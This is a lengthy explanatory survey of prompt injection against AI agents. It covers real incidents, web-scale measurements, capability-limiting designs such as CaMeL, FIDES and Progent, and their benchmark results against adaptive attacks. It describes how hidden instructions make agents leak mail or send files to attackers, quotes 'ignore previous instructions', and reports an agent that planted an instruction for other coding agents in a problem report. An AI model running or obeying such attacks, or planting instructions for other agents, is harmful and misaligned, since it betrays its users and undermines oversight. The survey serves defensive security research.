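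Cline's public advisory is a clearer example. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces it under GitHub's separate numbering system, lists the cause as a compromised publishing key. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* describes how a researcher grew suspicious of the "low" severity rating and traced the incident to Khan's prompt injection. A search for injection attacks in such advisories would probably miss this one, which may help explain why OWASP's incident data contain so few.

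Whether a flaw is fixed can also depend on the customer's settings. Måløy found three ways for hidden instructions in outside email to manipulate Copilot in Outlook, including one that put internal material into replies to the attacker. All three are listed as CVE-2026-55145. iTnews reports that Microsoft's fix works only if the customer has switched on a setting that labels outside senders. Måløy also found a way to plant false memories in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed automatically for every customer.

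A claim that nobody has exploited a flaw is only as reliable as the records behind it. In 2025 researchers showed that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature collect private mail and send it out. The request that sent the mail out came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its own computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw, known as ShadowLeak, and no attacks on real victims came to light. The vendor's logs are better evidence in such cases, but outsiders can't inspect them.

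### Who uses prompt injection?

Hidden instructions are already on the web, though mostly for petty purposes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Site operators had planted about 80% of the injections on their own sites. Many injections told AI systems to return random numbers or stop work, apparently to frustrate automated visitors, and others were meant to promote a product or expose bots.

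The researchers also tested whether the instructions worked, running 5,200 page-summary trials across 13 models. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. Khodayari and colleagues call in-page injection "widespread", which overstates a finding of 285 sites out of 24.8 million. However, a search for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would miss an attack worded like EchoLeak's polite business email.

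Google scanned the same archive and found mainly pranks, attempts to influence search results and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but they looked like experiments by individuals. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which did its own study, found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Identical wording on many sites may point to organised tools, as Forcepoint thought, but people also copy jokes and anti-bot tricks from one another. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

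Legitimate businesses use the technique too. Microsoft found that 31 companies had hidden more than 50 different prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told a visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. In December 2026, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud would stop sending agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, which it had used as part of its measures against abuse.

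There is less evidence of criminal use. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint saw injection tools advertised on closed criminal forums at prices starting around $150 a month. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but not that the tools work. Hackers did take over prominent Instagram accounts in 2026 by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison doubts that this counts as prompt injection, since the bot had the power to reassign accounts and the attackers simply asked it to.

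An AI agent has also attempted prompt injection without a criminal directing it. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real software project for part of its exercise. Among other things, it hid an instruction for other coding agents in a problem report. The institute believes no harm resulted.

### The disaster that has not happened

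None of these sources documents a large financial loss from prompt injection. Willison had predicted that coding agents would have a "challenger disaster" in 2026, a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after managers had grown used to a known fault. On 20 May he wrote that it had not happened yet. On 8 August he repeated the prediction and said he would dearly like to be wrong by the end of the year. His posts on prompt injection up to mid-September describe nothing on that scale, and the Alibaba Cloud case in December was far smaller.

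Criminals do not seem to have used prompt injection for a major theft, which counts against the pessimists' view because coding agents spread quickly during the year and researchers kept publishing attacks that worked. As with OWASP's low incident count, better-trained models and easier ways to steal may be part of the reason. Researchers probably also helped by reporting flaws privately before criminals found them. If the prediction fails, that will be evidence that people overestimated the short-term danger, but it won't show that the remaining attack routes are closed.

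The Cline incident came closest to what Willison had in mind. Someone published software under the name of a popular developer tool, and for eight hours, users installed it. The harm was small mainly because that person chose to add a harmless program.

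## How do designs that limit a deceived model work?

Vendors have mostly fixed leaks one at a time, after somebody demonstrated them. The critics would rather design systems that assume from the start that the model will be deceived. Their designs range from rules of thumb that a team can apply in an afternoon to complete systems that record where every piece of data came from.

### The lethal trifecta

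In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison named three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker who gets it to read their text can make it fetch private data and send that data to them.

Willison listed more than a dozen products in which this combination had allowed data theft. Vendors had usually responded by blocking the route by which data could leave, but a vendor can do this only for the tools it ships together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging tools into agents, encourages users to mix tools from different makers, and no maker controls the resulting combination. A single tool can also supply all three abilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read problem reports filed by strangers,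 read private code and publish proposed changes.

Removing any one of the three from the mail assistant would have a cost:

- Without private data, the assistant could not search old mail or files, so it could not answer questions from them. Even then the protection would be incomplete, because new mail is private too. A stranger's message could tell the model to send out the contents of a doctor's message that arrived the same morning.
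- Without untrusted content, it would read mail only from known senders. The user would lose summaries of new enquiries, and a known sender might still forward a stranger's text.
- Without a way to send data out, it could not reply to anyone or display outside images and links. The user would have to send every reply by hand.

For an assistant that mainly writes summaries, the ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to give up. However, the trifecta concerns only data theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to delete an invoice or leave a warning out of the summary does not need it to send data out.

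### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Property C includes deleting a file as well as sending one. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary "Email-Bot" that works much like the mail assistant.

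| Properties kept | Meta's version of the assistant | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from new contacts |
| A and C | It has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | Nearly everything, since a real inbox is sensitive |
| A and B | It sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to strangers |

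Most owners would choose the last version, but a message to a trusted recipient can still do harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker might want the assistant to email a coworker within the company and ask them to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert.

Meta also lets an agent change its properties during a session if the change breaks the attack. An agent could search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text from the web would still be in the model's context, but the model could no longer send out what it found in those systems. Meta presents the rule as protection against only the most serious consequences. The agent could still give a misleading answer, and a user could still approve a warning without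 reading it.

### Privileges that drop with the text

A deputy is much harder to confuse if it acts with the permissions of whoever made the request. The equivalent rule for a language model lowers its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Once the mail assistant opens a stranger's email, it may do only what the stranger could do, so it can't search the user's files or send mail in the user's name. It can still show the user a summary. If the sequence holds text from several people, the assistant keeps only the permissions they all share.

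The rule can also block work that the user wants. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. In a simple agent that tracks trust, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent is no longer allowed to take any consequential action. The user's request can therefore fail even when there is no attack.

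Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a similar principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. More elaborate designs try to keep the agent more useful by never letting the model that chooses the actions read the email.

### Two models and a controller

In April 2023, Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees outside content. A quarantined model reads outside content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

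1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches and stores the email without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model outputs a command to have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`.
5. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
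6. The privileged model outputs a command to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

A hidden instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot search or send anything. The privileged model receives only the names of the variables. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can then check that the output is one of those categories before passing it to the privileged model.

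Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model's output can also mislead the user directly. A summary might contain encoded private data, with instructions to paste the code into a website to see a funny picture.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a more basic flaw, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, where hidden text can make it return an attacker's address instead. The controller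 then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues, the DeepMind team, designed CaMeL to close this gap. The name is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". A "capability" here is a tag on a piece of data, not something the assistant can do.

Suppose the user tells the mail assistant to answer the latest enquiry with the document it asks for. CaMeL's trusted model turns the request into a program, written in a restricted form of the Python programming language. A simplified version might be:

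```
email = get_latest_email()
name = quarantined_model("Which document does this ask for?", email)
address = quarantined_model("Where should it go?", email)
document = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The trusted model writes the whole program before the email is fetched. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When it reaches a question about the email, it calls the quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a set form, such as a valid email address.

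The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value derived from another inherits its history, so `name` and `address`, which came from the email, both count as untrusted. The document has its own list of permitted readers.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function written in advance. The policy receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Here the policy might let the assistant send a document to an address only if the owner of that address is allowed to read it. If a genuine customer asks for a public brochure, the assistant sends it without interrupting the user.

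Suppose the email contains a hidden order to search for passwords and forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model may well be deceived, but the program has no line that searches for passwords or forwards the inbox, and the email cannot add one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Outside data may affect which existing branch of the program runs, but it cannot create a new one.

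A better attack would target the values the quarantined model returns. The hidden text could make it return "Salary review" as the document's name and the attacker's address as the destination. The program would run normally until its last line, where the policy check would fail because the attacker isn't permitted to read the salary review. The interpreter would then block the file from being sent or ask the user. With only the dual-model pattern, the program would have sent the file.

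The attacker still has some influence. They could have the assistant send any document that the policy lets them read, such as last year's price list in place of this year's. If the user had asked for a summary, the hidden text could make the quarantined model leave out an urgent message or invent a deadline. If the program had a branch for emergencies, a false report of an emergency could trigger it.

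CaMeL's protection of data is only as good as its policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies in their experiments, and in that form it protects the plan but not the values. CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. If the user pastes in a passage containing a hidden instruction, the trusted model reads it as part of the request.

Tags would be of little use in an ordinary agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) considers a policy that requires the subject and body of an outgoing message to be trusted. In an ordinary agent, one model reads an email and then writes the whole message, so every part of the message counts as untrusted and the policy always fails. In a CaMeL-style program, the subject and body can come from the user's request and only the address from the email, so the message can satisfy the policy even though the address is untrusted.

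Willison also notes a privacy benefit. The trusted model never receives the user's mail, so the company that hosts it doesn't either. The quarantined model has an easier task, so it could be a smaller model that runs on the user's own computer.

One weakness of CaMeL is that it checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL might spend a long time analysing an alert and detect only at the end that the program never requested approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, maps the program's possible steps and checks rules about the whole sequence before running any of it. If the program could break a rule, CaMeLoT gives the trusted model an example of the failure so that the model can repair the program.

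### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also separates the model that plans from the one that reads untrusted text. Its planner works like an ordinary agent, choosing each step after receiving the result of the previous one, so it does not need a complete program in advance.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. If the agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. The permitted readers of a summary of both are

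{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Ordinary software then applies two kinds of policy. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The confidentiality policy allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. With the confidentiality policy alone, an injection can still cause an action, but the action can't give data to the wrong people.

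FIDES keeps the planner trusted by hiding untrusted data in variables, as the dual-model pattern does. It hides only the parts that would change the conversation's label. For example, it would put the body of an email in a variable but let the planner see a time that the mail system itself had recorded.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to check the last three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES has the quarantined model answer yes or no and shows the planner only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar without seeing its contents.

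A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction. The answer is still untrusted, so the owner must write a policy with an exception for answers this short. An attacker could use the exception to create a false meeting, but not to make the planner search the user's files.

FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in when it makes decisions. CaMeL fixes the possible steps before any outside data arrives, while FIDES lets the planner react to results and controls how much untrusted information reaches it. The FIDES planner can also open a variable and read all of it, but it then loses permissions.

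The formal guarantee in FIDES covers direct flows of data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data behind those choices. Ayush Paul's alphabetical links exploited a similar weakness in Claude. The guarantee also assumes that data is labeled correctly. In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only permitted readers, although someone might have shared it more widely.

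### Progent: rules for each tool

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent's model read everything and controls only the tool calls it makes. Its policies are rules about tools and their arguments. One rule might allow the agent to read the 20 most recent emails, and another might allow it to send Slack messages to Alice but nobody else. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

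A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request, before it sees any outside text. But the agent may discover later that it needs more permissions. In one example, a user asks the agent to do what Alice's to-do email says. Only after opening the email does the agent learn that it has to read other mail and post a summary to Slack. The language model then proposes a new policy, and a solver (a program that settles questions of formal logic) compares it with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

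A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow what the rules allow. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. Suppose one of the other emails contains a hidden order to forward the inbox to an attacker. The order might lead the language model to propose a rule that allows this, but the solver would class the change as an expansion however reasonable it sounded. The owner can have a person review expansions or set the software to refuse them all. The owner can also set it to approve them all, but that gives up this protection.

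Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, Progent does not track where a value came from. If it allows Slack messages to Alice with any text, a hidden instruction can determine the text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. It also doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers. However, developers can place it between an existing agent and its tools without redesigning the agent.

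*ToolFence* (2026) combines elements of both approaches. It keeps the ordinary agent and sets permissions for each tool, but a permission can also specify where an argument must come from. This is meant to catch an attacker who changes only the recipient and not the choice of tool.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They advise developers to build agents for narrower jobs and describe six patterns for doing so.

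| Pattern | How it limits the model | Example of use | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A shop's chatbot that links customers to their last order or their password settings | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Sending today's schedule to the user's boss | Change the text of the message |
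| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Finding this month's invoices in a folder | Get their own file counted as an invoice |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside text only through variables | Writing to an address found in an email | Substitute another address |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Reformatting the schedule before sending it | Change the text of the message |
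| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | A car dealer's chatbot that quotes prices | Affect the database search, but not give the model orders about the quote |

CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. Map-reduce suits the recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a separate model reads each CV and may return only a number, hidden text in one CV can raise that candidate's score but can't lower anyone else's.

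For an assistant that handles mail and a calendar, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and the dual-model pattern. They expect users to lose little functionality, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what an email contains. That holds for "tell my regular collaborators that I'm on holiday next week", but not for Alice's to-do list, because the assistant must read the email to know which actions to take.

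Another option is to have the user confirm each action, which preserves most of the assistant's functions but relies on the user to spot the attack. A hidden instruction could make the assistant encode private data in a draft using characters that don't appear on screen, and even a careful user would then approve it.

### The older principles behind these designs

Security engineers worked out most of these ideas decades ago. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, and Progent applies it to each task separately. James Anderson's 1972 report described the reference monitor, a checkpoint that every access must pass, that other programs can't tamper with, and that is small enough for people to verify. CaMeL's interpreter and Progent's rule checker are meant to be reference monitors for tool calls. Kenneth Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s,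 keeps less trusted data from corrupting more trusted data. In one version, a program's level of trust falls to that of the least trusted data it has read, which is nearly the same as dropping a model's privileges.

### What products have adopted

Commercial products have adopted simpler limits, such as the sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and programs an agent can reach. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security company Sophos, explains that users often have to switch sandboxes on themselves. The agent OpenClaw can run its tools in a separate container for each session, but its documentation warns that this is "not a perfect security boundary". With another tool, nono, the core of the operating system enforces a list of what the agent may access, and the model cannot override it. Sandboxes are useful for coding agents but would do little for the mail assistant,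 which causes harm by sending mail through a tool it is allowed to use.

Other products restrict outbound traffic. Developers who give OpenAI's coding agent Codex access to the internet can limit it to a list of approved domains and certain types of request. OpenAI labels this setting "Elevated Risk". Data can still get out through approved domains, as the leaks through Google Forms and Anthropic's own service showed.

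In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that goes further. Lockdown Mode was at first for organisations, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. It turns off agent mode and Deep Research, and it restricts images in responses. ChatGPT can still browse, but only stored copies of web pages, so if a hidden instruction tells it to open a web address with private data in it, no request leaves OpenAI's network. Willison (2026) wrote that the setting "looks really good".

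Lockdown Mode restricts the external communication part of the trifecta and leaves the private data and untrusted content in place. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting does not prevent injections from appearing in the content ChatGPT processes. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still lead to a wrong answer. OpenAI also does not guarantee that data can't leak, because connected apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques may still allow it.

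Lockdown Mode also covers less than its name suggests. It does not affect Codex's network access, and a personal user can turn it off for a single chat. On personal accounts, it blocks apps from making changes in outside services when those changes would conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them not to allow actions whose effects an attacker might see, but Lockdown Mode does not turn off every app automatically. A company could therefore turn it on for all its staff and still let a connected mail app send messages to any address.

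## Do designs that limit capability hold up, and what do they cost?

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of which relied on a model or filter to recognise an attack. They did not test designs such as CaMeL and Progent, which restrict what a deceived model can do. The developers of these designs had also reported attack success rates close to zero, mostly against fixed attacks. A few researchers have since tested such designs against attackers who adapt. The restrictions held up far better than filters, but some of the protected agents could no longer do much of their work.

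### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, the set of everyday tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments with working tools and invented data: an office workspace with email and a calendar, a Slack team, a bank account and a travel agency. They wrote 97 tasks for a user, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

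40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

test cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In each case the attacker's text is somewhere the agent will probably read, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the environment to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

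Testers report the attack success rate alongside the share of tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is very easy to build a defence against any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so others could add adaptive attacks. Most developers of later defences used only the attacks that came with it.

### What the developers reported

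With OpenAI's o3 model, an agent protected by CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop all failed. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures from the CaMeL paper, add that the protected agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. AI companies usually charge by the token, so each task would cost nearly three times as much.

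Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, they had the software approve every proposed expansion of its rules. The result therefore shows how well a language model can write the rules, not how well the approval step works. Rules written from the user's request and never updated still cut attack success to 2.5%.

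When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would always refuse to add a malicious address, and a real user may not recognise one. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have few questions to answer.

Shi and colleagues also left out two of the attacker's goals, in which hidden text persuades the agent to choose a different hotel. They argue that someone who controls the information about a hotel could simply change it. That is reasonable if the attacker controls the hotel's own page, but less so if the attacker controls one guest review among many.

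### Attackers who adapt

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues warned that confidence in these designs was premature, because it rested mainly on the same kind of test that had made filters look strong. Shi and colleagues had, however, tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including text meant to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools, and attack success rose only slightly.

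Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran everything three times. In their adaptive attack, they described the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it. On average, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

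These averages include the workspace tasks, where no attack worked even without Progent. In the example the researchers examined, the small model answered the user's question and ignored the hidden instruction. When those tasks are excluded, Progent cut attack success from about 39% to 6%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 4% of the time.

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably weak. The researchers suspect that the gentler wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one attack template on one weak model and did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only permitted tools. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security products on the same approach. The experiment is a useful independent check on Progent, but it does not show that Progent would withstand a skilled attacker.

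The share of tasks completed correctly under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had not seen this with GPT-4o. A weak model probably writes poor rules, which then block legitimate work.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger adaptive test on ten defences and five models. Over six rounds, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an injection, received the number of user tasks it had hijacked, analysed why it had failed on the others and wrote a new one. It was not told which defence it faced and was shown only its successes, so it was in much the same position as a stranger writing to a mail assistant. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack, followed by the adaptive attack's success rate.

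| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

On GPT-4o Mini, the same method raised attack success against the filter PIGuard from zero to 28.0%. One injection that got past the filter looked like an ordinary bill with updated payment details and contained no sentence that read as an order. Such rewording does little against CaMeL, which checks where a value came from rather than how the text sounds. All of CaMeL's failures were in the travel environment, which includes attacks on the choice of hotel. CaMeL was not designed to stop those attacks, so they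 probably account for some of the failures.

Six rounds is a small number, though, and none of these studies tested CaMeL or Progent as severely as Nasr and colleagues' test would. The low rates are therefore good evidence that these designs hold up against ordinary adaptive attackers, but weaker evidence that they hold up against the best ones.

CaMeL reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by 25 to 51 percentage points, much more than the 7 points its developers reported in the original test. CaMeL requires a model to write a correct program before seeing any outside data, and o3 may have been better at this than the small models in the table. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Flash was the most capable of the five models without a defence and lost the most.

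### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. For example, to pay a bill, the agent reads a file and sends the money, and it can work out both steps from the request. Such tasks suit designs that fix the plan early. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from outsiders, so a defence can ignore all outside instructions with little loss in benchmark performance.

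Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 harder tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. They take about seven steps on average, twice as many as tasks in AgentDojo. Every task requires replanning and includes a legitimate outside instruction, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, and a fixed attack succeeded 37.8% of the time. With Progent it completed 6.7%, and with CaMeL it completed none. CaMeL also scored zero with the three other models in the main comparison, because its program could not include steps that the agent would discover only later. Its attack success rate was also zero, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks. Progent failed because the model writing its rules had to consider more than 30 tools on average, and its mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked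 nearly every useful tool.

The test is deliberately harsh because it includes only the kind of task that suits CaMeL least, whereas a real mail assistant would also get plenty of simple requests. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which many of these designs do when a step is unexpected. Even so, the results show that AgentDojo made the designs look more practical than they are. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on these tasks, because it would have required writing extensive policies for each environment.

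Meta SecAlign, a trained model, looked better here. It completed 55% of the tasks and let through 9.0% of attacks, and Li and colleagues consider it a more viable candidate for real use. But the attack in this test was fixed, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search had succeeded against the same model 96% of the time.

Some newer designs recover part of the lost ability to complete tasks. DRIFT, which Li also led, drafts a plan and then uses a language model to evaluate departures from it. With GPT-4o, it completed 30% of the harder tasks. However, an attacker can try to manipulate that model, and in Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the adaptive attack succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as the fixed one.

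Another system, ROPE, checks whether a sensitive detail, such as the account to be paid, can be traced back to the user. On the harder tasks, GPT-4o Mini completed 43.3% with ROPE and 46.7% without it, while the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate dropped further, from 36.7% without ROPE to 25.0% with it. Ma led the work on both ROPE and this test of it, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds, much of the loss comes from fixing the plan too early or writing bad rules rather than from enforcing limits outside the model.

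Coding agents are harder to restrict because many of them act by typing commands into a shell, the text interface to a computer's operating system. Progent's rules apply to named tools with defined arguments, but a shell command can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted Progent's rules and CaMeL's central idea to such an agent and tested them on five models. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success. With the Progent version, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and the share of tasks GPT-4o Mini completed fell from 54.0% to 17.0%.

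Nguyen and colleagues apply this conclusion only to their own adaptations, which left out CaMeL's interpreter. Their scoring may also have counted some attacks that the rules blocked as successes, because a language model read each transcript and marked the agent as compromised if the injection had changed what the agent tried to do, even if the attempt failed. The loss of useful work is harder to attribute to the study's methods.

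### What enforcement leaves open

A design can enforce its rules correctly and still fail to protect users if it trusts the wrong text. Narisetty and colleagues regard the first step, deciding which text to trust, as the least developed part of these designs. Nearly all the designs share CaMeL's weakness to hostile text that the user pastes in. A developer can also forget to label a source, and FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

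Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a company that uses one CaMeL agent to search a database, another to coordinate the work and a third to handle email. An attacker hides an instruction in the database. The first two agents receive it as tool output and treat it as untrusted. The coordinator then passes the text to the email agent, which protects its plan from its own tools but not from the coordinator. The email agent's planning model reads the text directly as a request and sends private information to the attacker.

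The rules can also allow too much. If the mail assistant may send any file to anyone in the user's address book, an attacker who gets added to the address book can receive any file. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), discussing Progent, points out that writing tight rules by hand for every task is slow and error-prone. Having a model write them saves time, but hostile text can prompt the model to expand what the rules allow, and the owner then depends on someone to refuse the change.

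Even an honest request can produce the wrong rules. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without already knowing which ones to trust.

Like FIDES, CaMeL is vulnerable to side channels, which let an observer infer private data from what the agent does. Suppose a program opens a page on an outside website only if a private file mentions a merger. The request contains no private data, but the website's owner can learn about the merger from the visit. CaMeL's developers demonstrated this kind of leak in their own system, and another in which the attacker triggers an error and learns from its effects. Closing such leaks makes the enforcing software more complicated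 and therefore harder to verify.

Finally, neither CaMeL nor Progent is meant to stop a hidden instruction that only falsifies the mail assistant's summary. The assistant takes no forbidden action, so the software has nothing to block, but the user may still cause harm by acting on the false summary.

Poireault reports that Ariel Fogel called the lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two "helpful heuristics" but not complete defences, because researchers had shown attacks that worked with only two of the three properties present. Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, so this does not contradict him, but it is a reason not to treat removing one property as proof of safety.

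Fogel added that allow-lists, which permit only approved actions, had made some attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already approved. In other cases, the agent's output had changed the boundaries of its sandbox. It is therefore safer to judge each approved command by the worst thing it can do and to store the limits where the agent can't edit them.

### Is the protection worth the lost work?

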